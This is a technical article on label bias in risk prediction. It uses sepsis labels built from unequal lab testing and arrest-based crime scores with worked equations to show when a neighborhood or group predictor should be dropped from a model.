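Hospital records can contain the same kind of error. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, report that developers often build labels from laboratory results and count untested patients as not having the condition. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are trained this way. The detection rate then corresponds to the share of sick patients whom doctors test. If doctors test sick patients in one group less often, the labels miss a larger share of that group's cases.

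A lower testing rate doesn't by itself show that this has happened, because the group may need the test less. Chang and colleagues therefore distinguish "disparate censorship," where groups have different testing rates, from "undertesting," where doctors test equally at-risk patients at different rates. Even undertesting creates no label error if every untested patient is healthy. In records from a Boston hospital, the researchers found that Black patients were less likely than White patients to receive several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. They say this doesn't definitively prove undertesting.

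A follow-up by Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched emergency visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, complaint and urgency score. At the Boston hospital, matching reduced the gap in complete blood counts from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7, with 63.0% of White patients and 61.3% of Black patients tested. For blood cultures, the matched rates were 10.3% for White patients and 9.5% for Black patients. But Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test, which detects heart damage (19.3%, compared with 17.2% of White patients). Results were similar at a second hospital, in Michigan. So the direction of any label error may depend on which test defines the label.

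The formula for the two areas gives a rough idea of how much these small differences could matter. Suppose doctors order cultures for 90% of infected patients in one group and 83% in the other. These figures are invented, because the study measured testing among all patients rather than only infected ones, but their ratio is roughly the same as in the matched visits. Dropping group membership then improves predictions of infection only if the better-tested group's true infection rate is between about 8% below and 6% above the other group's. Outside that range, the model predicts better with group membership, despite the unequal testing. There may still be other reasons to leave race out of a medical score.

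It also matters which group doctors undertest. In simulations, Chang and colleagues found that a model ranked patients much better in one group than the other when the higher-risk group was undertested, but that the gap was small when the lower-risk group was undertested. The example of the two areas shows why. In cases A and B, the police miss more offenders in the area with less crime, which exaggerates a real difference. If the true rates are instead 30% in the first area and 20% in the second, the recorded rates are 9% and 12%, so the safer area looks more dangerous. The signs of b and c are then opposite, and area should be dropped from the model.

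### Predictors that add nothing about the true outcome

If Z has no information about the true outcome beyond what X provides, T is zero for everybody and Δ = E[R²], which cannot be negative. Dropping Z then never increases the overall squared error, whatever the label error looks like, and reduces it if Z predicts any part of that error. This doesn't require a constant proxy slope, and Z can be a whole list of variables. (Khani and Liang's counterexample depended on a shortage of data.)

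An example in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows the effect. The retained predictors determine the true label completely, so group membership adds no information about it. Group A's labels are all correct. In group B, which is four times as large, 70% of the true negatives are recorded as positives. Among true negatives, where the right prediction is 0, the full model predicts 0 for group A and 0.7 for group B, while the reduced model predicts 0.56 for both. The mean squared error is 0.39 for the full model and 0.31 for the reduced model. Both models predict the true positives correctly.

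However, predictions improve only on average. Group B's error among true negatives falls from 0.49 to 0.31, while group A's rises from zero to 0.31 because group B's bad labels now affect its predictions too. Wang, Liu and Levy use the example to make the related point that fairness constraints that ignore such errors can harm the group with accurate labels.

As with the sign condition, only the relation among people with the same X matters, so a zero correlation in the whole population doesn't justify dropping a variable. A developer also can't treat a weak relation as no relation, because the error slope may be even weaker.

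### Comparing the cases

Different true rates and detection rates in the two areas can produce every combination of b and s. In the table, slopes are in percentage points, and each pair of figures gives the first area, then the second. The case where b and s have the same sign and s is larger than b also arises when detection is equal, if the proxy is on an inflated scale.

| Error slope s compared with true slope b | True rates | Detection rates | b | s | c | Better model | Does the opposite-sign condition detect it? |
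|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, or opposite sign and smaller | 20%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 10 | −7 | 3 | Full | – |
| Same sign and smaller | 20%, 30% | 30%, 60% | 10 | 2 | 12 | Full | – |
| Same sign and larger | 20%, 22% | 30%, 60% | 2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | Reduced | No |
| Opposite sign and larger | 30%, 20% | 30%, 60% | −10 | 13 | 3 | Reduced | Yes |
| b is zero and s is not | 20%, 20% | 30%, 60% | 0 | 6 | 6 | Reduced | Yes |

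The proxy slope c is the only slope visible in the records, and it is positive in every row. It is 3 points in both the first and fourth rows, but the area belongs in the model in only one of them.

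## Why can neighborhood mislead a model trained on arrests?

In the example of the two areas, the area was the model's only predictor. Most criminal risk scores also use a person's past arrests, which police made under the same unequal enforcement. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how this affects neighborhood as a predictor, using an invented model simple enough to work out by hand.

### The five equations

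| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z = e | How heavily the police enforce the law in the person's neighborhood |
| B₀ = βZ + u₀ | Past criminal behavior, which may be related to the neighborhood |
| B₁ = βZ + u₁ | Future criminal behavior, with the same relation to the neighborhood |
| A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + w₀ | Past arrests, which rise with both policing and past behavior |
| A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + w₁ | Future arrests, which rise with both policing and future behavior |

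The noise terms e, u₀, u₁, w₀ and w₁ stand for everything else that affects each variable. They are normally distributed and independent of each other, except that u₀ and u₁ have covariance δ. Because of this covariance, people who offended more than their neighbors in the past tend to do so again. None of the four weights is negative. Z, B₀, B₁, A₀ and A₁ each have a mean of 0, and the variances of the noise terms are set so that each also has a variance of 1. A value of 1 for arrests therefore means one standard deviation above the average rather than one arrest.

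The records contain only neighborhood and arrests. The true outcome is future behavior B₁, and the proxy label is future arrests A₁. The model keeps the past arrest record A₀ as a predictor, and neighborhood Z is the candidate for exclusion. The weight α creates the label bias.

A positive β could mean that policing causes crime, or that police departments send more officers to areas with more crime. The calculations below are the same either way because they use only the resulting covariances. The model leaves out any effect of arrests on later behavior. Mikhaeil and colleagues, who reuse the model, mention that a more elaborate version could include one such effect, deterrence.

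### Two people with the same record

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two hypothetical people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Suppose that where people live has little to do with how they behave. Since the police catch a larger share of offenses in the heavily policed neighborhood, the person there probably committed fewer offenses to get the same record. If behavior persists, that person will probably commit fewer in the future. But the police will still be watching that neighborhood more closely, so the same person is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests predicts arrests, so it gives the higher score to the person who is less likely to offend.

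Policing and past behavior both affect a person's past record, which makes the record a collider. Even if policing and past behavior are unrelated in the whole population, they are negatively related among people with the same record. As Pearl (2013) explains in *Linear Models*, evidence against one cause of an observed event makes the other cause more probable. This effect is known as Berkson's paradox or "explaining away." According to Pearl, experienced reviewers at reputable journals have rejected papers because they did not believe it could happen.

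The size of the effect follows from a method that Pearl traces to the geneticist Sewall Wright. To find the covariance of two standardized variables, we multiply the weights along each path between them and add up the products, ignoring paths on which two arrows meet head to head. There are two paths from neighborhood to past arrests, a direct one with weight α and one through past behavior with weight βγ, so their covariance is α + βγ. For people with the same record, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then use

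Cov(B₁, Z | A₀) = Cov(B₁, Z) − Cov(B₁, A₀) · Cov(Z, A₀).

When β is zero, the first term vanishes. The only path from future behavior to past arrests goes through past behavior and has weight δγ, so the covariance is −αγδ. All three weights must be positive for the covariance to be negative. If α were zero, past arrests would not depend on policing. If γ were zero, they would not depend on behavior, and if δ were zero, past behavior would not predict future behavior.

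Researchers who estimate causes usually treat this kind of relation as a nuisance. *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing* warns that controlling for a collider opens a previously closed path between variables. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls the resulting relation a statistical artifact, because changing one variable would not change the other. The relation is still useful for prediction. A model trained on actual behavior should give neighborhood a negative weight to correct the record for policing, but one trained on future arrests learns a positive weight instead.

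### The numbers when neighborhood has no relation to behavior

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and vary β. When β = 0, policing and behavior each account for 16% of the variance in arrests, and the other 68% is noise.

Neighborhood has a covariance of 0.4 with arrests in both periods. Past and future arrests are connected through neighborhood (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and through behavior (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064), which gives a covariance of 0.224. The reduced model therefore predicts 0.224·A₀. For the full model, the usual formulas for two predictors give

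- weight on A₀: (0.224 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.076
- weight on Z: (0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.370

so it predicts 0.076·A₀ + 0.370·Z. Most of the weight has moved from the record to the neighborhood.

The table gives the root mean squared error, the square root of the mean squared error.

| Prediction | Error on future arrests | Error on future behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1 | 1 |
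| Reduced model | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| Full model | 0.914 | 1.068 |

Adding neighborhood makes the model better at predicting arrests but so much worse at predicting behavior that giving everyone the same score would be more accurate. The model without neighborhood doesn't predict behavior well either, but even the best prediction of behavior from both predictors, 0.190·A₀ − 0.076·Z, has an error of 0.985, because a record this noisy contains little information about behavior.

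Adding neighborhood raises the squared error on behavior by 0.162, from 0.978 to 1.140. The identity V − 2C gives the same figure. V, the fall in squared error on arrests, is 0.950 − 0.835 = 0.115. C is the full model's weight on neighborhood multiplied by the covariance of neighborhood and future behavior given the record, or 0.370 × (−0.064) = −0.024. The −2C term, which comes from the collider, therefore adds the remaining 0.047. The exact condition also gives 0.162, the difference between the 0.167 of the variance in the label error and the 0.005 of the variance in behavior that neighborhood explains beyond the record.

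Suppose the two people with the same record are both one standard deviation above average in past arrests. One lives in a neighborhood where policing is one standard deviation above average, and the other lives in a neighborhood where it is one standard deviation below.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future behavior | 0.114 | 0.267 |
| Reduced model's prediction | 0.224 | 0.224 |
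| Full model's prediction | 0.446 | −0.293 |

The full model ranks the riskier person, who is from the lightly policed neighborhood, below the other person and well below the population average. The reduced model gives both people the same prediction, but that prediction is closer to the truth for each of them.

The score still reflects policing after neighborhood is dropped, because policing also affects the past record. People in a neighborhood one standard deviation above average in policing behave no differently from anyone else, but on average they score 0.09 higher under the reduced model and 0.40 higher under the full model. Mikhaeil and colleagues likewise find that both models' prediction errors are correlated with neighborhood policing. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes the same mechanism in pretrial risk tools, many of which add up points for prior arrests, convictions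 and missed court dates. People in heavily policed communities accumulate these points faster, including people who commit no violent offenses.

### When neighborhood is related to behavior

The full model's weight on neighborhood is positive for all permitted values of β. The covariance of neighborhood and future arrests given the record equals (α + βγ) multiplied by 1 minus the covariance of past and future arrests, and neither factor can be negative. The true slope b, by contrast, starts below zero and rises with β. With the other weights at 0.4, the two slopes and the root mean squared errors on behavior are:

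| β | True slope b | Proxy slope c | Error, reduced model | Error, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.076 | 0.370 | 0.989 | 1.068 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.405 | 0.980 | 1.042 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.440 | 0.967 | 1.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.474 | 0.949 | 0.967 |
| 0.4 | 0.269 | 0.508 | 0.923 | 0.917 |
| 0.6 | 0.427 | 0.571 | 0.842 | 0.783 |

The true slope reaches zero when

β = (αβ + β²γ + γδ)(α + βγ),

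which at these settings is at a β of about 0.086. Above that value the signs agree and the opposite-sign condition no longer applies. But dropping neighborhood still helps as long as b is less than half of c, which holds up to a β of about 0.376. The sign condition therefore detects less than a quarter of the range in which neighborhood should go.

The chart in the paper by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues shows the same pattern. The full model predicts arrests better across the whole horizontal axis, which is labeled from 0 to 0.6, while the reduced model predicts behavior better on the left of the chart and worse on the right. In the accompanying text, they write only that the reduced model does better for "small values of β" and explain this by the opposite signs. That explanation is correct for β up to 0.086. Between 0.086 and 0.376, people in heavily policed neighborhoods are more likely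 to offend than others with the same record, and the full model predicts behavior worse because it overestimates the difference.

The second threshold also depends on measuring arrests and behavior in standard deviations, while the first would be the same on any scale.

### Without the past record

Suppose now that the developer has no past record, so the choice is between predicting from neighborhood alone and giving everyone the average. The true slope is simply β, and the proxy slope is α + βγ. Once β is above zero, both are positive and the sign condition never applies. Dropping neighborhood helps if β is less than half of α + βγ, which rearranges to

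β < α / (2 − γ).

At the usual settings, the threshold is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, compared with 0.376 when the model includes the record. Between these values, the right decision about neighborhood depends on whether the record is in the model. At β = 0.3, for example, the errors on behavior are:

| Predictors | Error on future behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Neighborhood | 0.979 |
| Past record | 0.949 |
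| Past record and neighborhood | 0.967 |

Neighborhood improves the prediction when it is the only predictor, but makes it worse when added to a model that already uses the record. Including the record lowers the true slope from 0.300 to 0.186, because the record already reflects some of the difference in behavior between neighborhoods and because it is a collider. The proxy slope falls much less, from 0.520 to 0.474. A developer who tested neighborhood on its own, even against perfect data on behavior, could therefore wrongly conclude that it would improve the finished model.

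### Two descriptions of the cause

The two versions of the paper summarize the causal pattern differently. In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warn about a feature that, together with the true outcome, directly causes "the remaining features." In the published abstract, the feature and the true outcome directly cause "the proxy outcome." In the arrest model, "the remaining features" refers to the past record and "the proxy outcome" to future arrests.

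The preprint's description is slightly loose, since future behavior cannot cause past arrests. Past behavior helps cause them, and it is related to future behavior through δ. The published description fits the equations literally but leaves out the collider, which the body of the published paper still uses to explain the negative sign.

We can separate the two links by letting policing affect arrests in only one period, while keeping β at zero and every variable's variance at 1. The paper uses one α for both periods, but the same calculation applies.

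| Policing affects | True slope b | Proxy slope c | Change in squared error from adding neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past and future arrests | −0.076 | 0.370 | +0.162 |
| Future arrests only | 0 | 0.400 | +0.160 |
| Past arrests only | −0.076 | −0.030 | −0.003 |

If policing affects only future arrests, including neighborhood does almost as much damage as when policing affects both past and future arrests, even though past arrests are no longer a collider. Neighborhood doesn't predict behavior in this case, but it does predict the label error. If policing affects only past arrests, the true slope is negative, and so is the proxy slope, because people who offend less are also arrested less. The model then learns to use neighborhood to correct the arrest record for policing, which improves its predictions a little. So the link to future arrests causes most of the harm, while the link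 to past arrests makes the true slope negative. The two slopes have strictly opposite signs only when both links are present.

The second link matters more when β is positive. If policing affects only future arrests, dropping neighborhood helps up to a β of about 0.267. If policing also affects past arrests, dropping neighborhood helps up to a β of 0.376.

### How large are the weights in practice?

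In the table, γ is always 0.4 and the model includes the past record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues report that the general pattern is largely the same at other settings. However, the thresholds can change a lot.

| α | δ | Change in squared error at β = 0 | Signs are opposite for β below | Dropping neighborhood helps for β below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.162 | 0.086 | 0.376 |
| 0.4 | 0 | +0.134 | Never | 0.25 |
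| 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.183 | 0.20 | Every possible value |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.012 | 0.017 | 0.084 |

When behavior doesn't persist (δ = 0), the threshold is the same as without the record, because past behavior provides no information about the future. When behavior is very persistent, neighborhood should always be excluded. At δ = 0.8, β cannot exceed about 0.45, because neighborhood and persistence together cannot explain more than 100% of the variation in behavior. When α is small, including neighborhood does almost no harm at β = 0 and helps at quite low values of β.

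Few studies measure α directly, because doing so requires a record of offenses that does not come from the police. Speeding is one exception. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), the mobile phone study mentioned earlier, compared nearly 800,000 speeding stops in ten American cities with driving data from about 270,000 drivers. Small census areas home to 10% of a city's residents accounted for 56% to 76% of its stops. Time spent speeding was almost unrelated to the share of non-White residents in an area, but police in Mesa, Arizona, stopped more drivers in areas with more non-White residents, and police in Houston stopped fewer.

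These results support a positive α for speeding, but they don't support setting β to zero. Behavior can be unrelated to an area's racial makeup and still be related to how heavily the police patrol it. Cai and colleagues found that stops per unit of driving time were about 70% higher where the share of time spent speeding was one standard deviation above the city's average. Officers went partly where drivers were speeding, so β in the model is above zero.

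The weights probably also differ by offense. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offenses, which the police find by looking for them. For violent crime, the earlier studies it reviews suggest that White offenders are at least as likely to be arrested as Black offenders. These findings are about race, not neighborhoods, so they don't determine α. But if enforcement of violent crime is also more even across neighborhoods, a score trained on violent rearrests would be closer to the table's last row than to its first. Even a modest relation between neighborhood and violence would then justify keeping neighborhood in the model.

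## Does the rule hold for rankings?

Doubling every patient's risk score would change the score's mean squared error, but a hospital that enrolls the hundred highest-scoring patients would still enroll the same people. Squared error also requires the prediction and the true outcome to be on the same scale. They were in the insurance example only because it fixed the cost of a chronic condition at $1,000.

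### A proxy on the wrong scale

Suppose that X, Z and a noise term e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that

Y = X + Z + e and Y′ = 3Y + more noise,

as if the true outcome were in yards and the proxy in feet. The reduced model predicts 3X and the full model predicts 3X + 3Z.

| Predictors | Squared error on Y | Squared error after ideal rescaling | Correlation with Y | Pairs in the right order |
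|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | – | 50% |
| X | 6 | 2 | 0.58 | 70% |
| X and Z | 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 80% |

A developer who went by the first column of errors would drop Z and then X, because predicting the average for everyone has the lowest error. The last column gives the share of pairs of people that the score ranks correctly. (For a jointly normal score and outcome with correlation r, this share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.) Both predictors are clearly useful by that measure.

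The exact condition leads to the same mistake, because the label error here is 2Y plus noise, so its slope on Z is twice the true slope. The same happens with every useful predictor whenever the proxy multiplies the true outcome by more than 2.

The full model in this example orders people exactly as the best prediction of the true outcome would. No other selection based on X and Z has a higher expected average of Y among the people selected, whatever the distributions. The same holds for yes/no labels with constant error rates that add up to less than 1. In both cases Z should stay in the model if the purpose is to rank people.

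### Correlation in place of squared error

The correlation between a score and the true outcome is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It lies between −1 and 1, and it stays the same if we multiply the score by a positive number or add a constant to it.

Correlation is also closely related to squared error. After the best linear rescaling, a forecast's root mean squared error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the outcome, where r is the correlation between forecast and outcome (Mayer and Yang, 2024, *Potential root mean square error skill score*). If both correlations are positive, ranking two models by correlation is therefore the same as ranking them by squared error after rescaling each one optimally. Rescaling can change a comparison considerably. Mayer and Yang compare solar power forecasts tuned to minimize squared error with others tuned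 to minimize absolute error. Before rescaling, the first set's root mean squared error was 36.1% lower than a simple reference forecast's, and the second set's was 33.7% lower. After rescaling, the figures were 36.4% and 36.1%.

They also warn that a badly biased forecast can have a high correlation with the true outcome. A judge who detains defendants whose predicted probability of reoffending exceeds a fixed threshold needs that probability to be accurate, so a high correlation is not enough. A developer with only a proxy label can't calculate the ideal rescaling of the forecast, because that requires data on the true outcome.

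### When an extra predictor raises the correlation

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues do not give a condition for correlation, but one follows from the quantities in their identity. As before, g is the reduced prediction, D is the adjustment that Z adds, V is the variance of D, and C is the covariance of D with the true outcome. We need three more quantities:

- q is the slope of Y on g, meaning the average rise in the true outcome per unit of the reduced prediction. We assume that it is positive.
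- k is the slope of Y on D, which is C/V, divided by q.
- w is the variance of D divided by the variance of g.

D averages to zero among people with the same X, so it is uncorrelated with g. The variance of the full prediction g + D is therefore the sum of the two variances, or (1 + w) times the variance of g. Its covariance with the true outcome is

Cov(g, Y) + C = q·Var(g) + kq·w·Var(g) = (1 + kw)·Cov(g, Y).

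Dividing this covariance by the standard deviations gives

correlation of full model = correlation of reduced model × (1 + kw) / √(1 + w).

The numerator is the growth in the score's covariance with the truth, and the denominator is the growth in its spread. Adding Z raises the correlation if and only if the numerator is larger, which means

k > (√(1 + w) − 1) / w.

The right side also equals 1/(1 + √(1 + w)), so it lies between 0 and 1/2. It is close to 1/2 when Z changes the predictions only a little and falls toward 0 as Z comes to dominate them.

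The developer can calculate this threshold from the records. If we put the proxy label in place of the true outcome, both slopes are 1, so k is 1 and, by the formula, adding Z multiplies the score's correlation with the proxy by √(1 + w). If Z raises that correlation from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. If Z doubles the correlation, the threshold is one third. The developer cannot calculate k, because it depends on the true outcome. It compares how much a point of the score is worth when it comes from Z with how much it is worth when it comes from the retained predictors. In the yards-and-feet example, k is 1 because the proxy inflates both kinds of point equally.

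### Which rules survive a change of scale

Multiplying the proxy label by a positive number changes both slopes by the same factor, so it does not change k or w. If C is zero or negative, k is too, so k is below the threshold, which is always positive. Adding Z then lowers the correlation to at most 1/√(1 + w) times its previous value, whatever the scale of the proxy label. The guarantee in Theorem 1 therefore holds for correlation as well as squared error, and so does the opposite-sign condition, as long as the proxy slope is constant.

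The assumption that q is positive matters. If the reduced model ranks people backwards, adding even a useless predictor can dilute the score and so raise the correlation toward zero.

The rule that a developer should drop Z when |s| > |b| does not carry over to rankings. It would remove Z in the yards-and-feet example, where Z raises the correlation from 0.58 to 0.82. It can also keep Z when Z lowers the correlation. In one example, X and Z are independent with variance 1, the true outcome is X + 0.2Z plus noise, and the proxy is 0.25X + 0.25Z plus noise. The true slope on Z is more than half the proxy slope, so the rule keeps Z, and adding Z lowers the squared error by 0.0375. But the full model gives Z as much weight as X, although Z's true slope is only a fifth of X's. With w = 1, k = 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.41, and adding Z cuts the correlation by 15%.

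Even when the reduced prediction is on the right scale (q = 1), the two criteria have different thresholds for k. Adding a predictor reduces squared error only if k is above 1/2, but it improves correlation at somewhat lower values too. A predictor with k between the two thresholds makes the scores too spread out but still puts people in a better order.

### The arrest model again

With the usual settings and no relation between neighborhood and behavior (β = 0), the covariances in the supplement by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a w of 2.29, a threshold of 0.36, and a ratio k of −0.29. Adding neighborhood raises the score's correlation with future arrests from 0.22 to 0.41 but lowers its correlation with future behavior from 0.16 to 0.03.

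Some of the harm measured by squared error came from the scale of the full model's predictions. Ideal rescaling would reduce that model's root mean squared error on behavior from 1.068 to just under 1. The score would still not be useful, because it would put only 51% of pairs in the right order, compared with 55% for the reduced model.

For larger values of β, the choice of yardstick can reverse the decision:

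| β | Correlation with behavior, reduced model | Correlation with behavior, full model | Better by correlation | Better by squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.030 | Reduced | Reduced |
| 0.1 | 0.204 | 0.127 | Reduced | Reduced |
| 0.2 | 0.256 | 0.225 | Reduced | Reduced |
| 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.324 | Full | Reduced |
| 0.4 | 0.384 | 0.423 | Full | Full |

The models with and without neighborhood have equal correlations with the true outcome at a β of about 0.28, and equal squared errors at 0.376. Between these values, leaving neighborhood out is better if the size of the prediction matters, and including it is better if only the order matters. Below 0.086, where the signs are opposite, leaving it out is better by both measures.

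### AUC and top-k selection

For a yes/no outcome, developers usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rather than the correlation. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, as Gneiting and Walz (2019) point out in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*. They extend it to outcomes that are amounts by averaging the AUC over every possible cutoff for turning the amount into a yes/no outcome.

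Top-k selection is closer to what a care program or a college does. It evaluates a model by the true outcomes of the k people with the highest scores, for example by how many turn out to be seriously ill. (Here k is the number of places, not the ratio above.) Isley and colleagues use it for graduate admissions, admitting the top 20% by predicted score and averaging the true scores of those admitted.

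If the score and the true outcome are jointly normal, both measures rise with the correlation, because once the two variables are expressed in standard deviations, only the correlation between them can vary. This also applies to a yes/no outcome that records whether an underlying normal quantity has passed some cutoff. Geneticists model disease this way. In *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, So and Sham (2010) calculate both the AUC and the share of cases among the people at highest risk from the disease's prevalence and the share of variance that the score explains, which is the squared correlation. In a simulation by Gneiting and Walz with 400 cases, normal predictors with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 had AUCs of 0.91, 0.72 and 0.61.

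This comparison works only if the prevalence is the same in both cases. Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, find that a genetic score must explain from 10% to 74% of the known genetic variance to reach an AUC of 0.75, depending on the disease. This problem does not arise when both models predict the same outcome.

The calculation for top-k selection is much older. In *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, Taylor and Russell (1939) objected to judging hiring tests by how much they reduce prediction error. By that standard, a test with a correlation of 0.50 is only 13% as good as a perfect one. But if half of all applicants would be satisfactory and the employer hires the top 30%, the same test raises the share of satisfactory hires from 50% to 74%. Their tables also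 apply to the arrest model, because it is jointly normal. Suppose a program selects the 10% of people with the highest scores and is meant to reach the 20% who will offend most. If it selected people at random, 20% of them would be in that group. The share is about 28% with the reduced model, whose correlation is 0.16, and between 20% and 22% with the full model, whose correlation is 0.03.

### Without normality

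Outside the normal case, two scores can have the same correlation with the outcome even though their top scorers have very different outcomes. Allred's *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* constructs two sets of 1,000 test takers, both with a correlation of 0.65 between test and performance. Everybody in the upper four score bands succeeds in one set, while many high scorers fail in the other.

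The opposite-sign condition is no guarantee for top-k selection either. Suppose X divides people into two equal strata, and within each stratum a third of people have each value of Z:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stratum, proxy label | 10 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Upper stratum, true outcome | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7.33 |
| Lower stratum, proxy label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower stratum, true outcome | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.33 |

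The proxy rises by 1 with each step in Z, while the true outcome has a negative covariance with Z in both strata. As the theory requires, adding Z raises the squared error (by 1.33) and lowers the correlation (from 0.83 to 0.79). But the full model does better at choosing people for a program with places for a sixth of the population. It selects people from the upper stratum who have a Z of 2, and their true outcomes average 8. The reduced model gives everyone in the upper stratum the same prediction, so the program has to draw lots among them and gets an average of 7.33. With places for a third of the population, the full model would do worse than the reduced model, with an average of 6.5.

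Zanger-Tishler and colleagues write that their formal results are about root mean squared error, and that their two case studies show the pattern extending to other measures. The case studies use AUC and the number of high-needs patients enrolled, with predictors that are not normally distributed, such as arrest counts and a yes/no indicator for heavily policed areas. The case studies can show that dropping a predictor improves the ranking in those data, but a developer with different data would have to check again.

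## What do tests on arrest and health-care data show?

Testing these results on real people requires data on their true outcomes. Hospital records come close to providing this, because they include illnesses as well as bills, but court records leave out undetected crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore measured medical need in their health-care case study and had to simulate offending in their criminal-justice one.

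### Simulated offending in one county

The criminal data cover felony arrests of 25,918 people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The proxy label is whether police arrested the person again. The full model predicts this from the person's age, number of earlier arrests, and whether the current arrest was in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionately large number of arrests. The reduced model leaves out the area, as many risk tools in use do. Neither model uses race, although the researchers kept only people recorded as Black or non-Hispanic White to simplify the sample.

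The rearrests are real, but a computer generated the offenses. Each person's probability of offending is

1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ.

Z is 1 if the arrest took place in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. The number ρ sets how much offending differs between the two kinds of area among people with the same age and number of past arrests. The researchers tried values from −2 to 2. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives these probabilities:

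| ρ | Arrested in a high-policing area | Arrested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9% | 43% |
| −1 | 21% | 43% |
| 0 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 67% | 43% |
| 2 | 85% | 43% |

This is a wide range. A ρ of 1 counts for as much as two more past arrests, and a ρ of 2 multiplies the odds of offending by 7.4.

The reduced model has a higher AUC than the full model when ρ is negative and a lower one when ρ is "sufficiently positive." The chart's scale runs from about 68% to 74%, so the two AUCs never differ by more than a few percentage points.

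ρ has to be sufficiently positive, not just above zero, because the model also has to rank people with different records. If two people have the same age and record, the full model puts the one from the high-policing area first, which is the better guess whenever ρ is above zero. But in an invented example with people of the same age, suppose the model has learned a weight of 0.6 on the area and 0.5 on each past arrest, while ρ is only 0.2. It then ranks a person from a high-policing area with one past arrest (0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1) above a person from elsewhere with two (1.0). The second person is more likely to offend, since the true values are 0.7 and 1.0, and the reduced model ranks this pair correctly. As in the half-slope rule, a predictor with the right sign can still make predictions worse if the proxy exaggerates its importance.

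The case study shows how much the choice of model depends on the assumed value of ρ. It uses the same arrest records for every value, so it provides no evidence about how people in the county really behave. A developer still has to decide which values of ρ are believable.

That is easy to get wrong, because ρ is conditional on age and past arrests and so does not compare overall offending rates between areas. The 2023 preprint by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues called it the "impact of neighborhood on criminal behavior," while the published version calls it a conditional relationship, which matches the formula. Someone who believes that people in the two kinds of area offend equally often might set ρ to zero, but by the reasoning of the five-equation arrest model it should be negative. In that model, the same belief led to a negative slope, because a given arrest record indicates less offending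 where policing is heavier.

The simulation's design also favors the reduced model. The weights on age and past arrests approximate those from a regression of *rearrest* on the same two predictors, so when ρ is zero, simulated offending follows almost the same equation that the reduced model learns. In reality, past arrests may predict offending less well than they predict rearrest, because policing affects both past arrests and rearrest. The simulation doesn't vary this difference.

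The area variable is also cruder than the policing variable in the arrest model. It records where the arrest took place, not where the person lives, and a district can have many arrests simply because it has a lot of crime. In that case a positive ρ would be more plausible.

### How evenly do arrests record offenses?

The argument for leaving the area out of the model depends on police detecting a larger share of offenses in some places than in others. For drug crime, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006), which found that 64% of the people arrested for delivering drugs in Seattle were Black and attributed the disparity to the police department's focus on crack cocaine, outdoor sales, and racially mixed parts of the city.

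Showing a disparity in detection requires an estimate of who delivers drugs as well as arrest figures. Beckett (2004), in *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, a report for a public defenders' group in a court case, describes the survey behind the estimate. Surveyors asked people at needle exchanges about the race of whoever had supplied their drugs, and 553 people described 909 deliveries. Black suppliers made 14.5% of these deliveries.

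It is tempting to set the 14.5% against the 64%, but about three quarters of the arrests were for crack, compared with 3.5% of the deliveries in the survey. Heroin allows a fairer comparison:

| Supplier's race | Share of reported heroin deliveries | Share of heroin delivery arrests |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 45% |
| Latino | 35% | 34% |
| Black | 7.5% | 16% |

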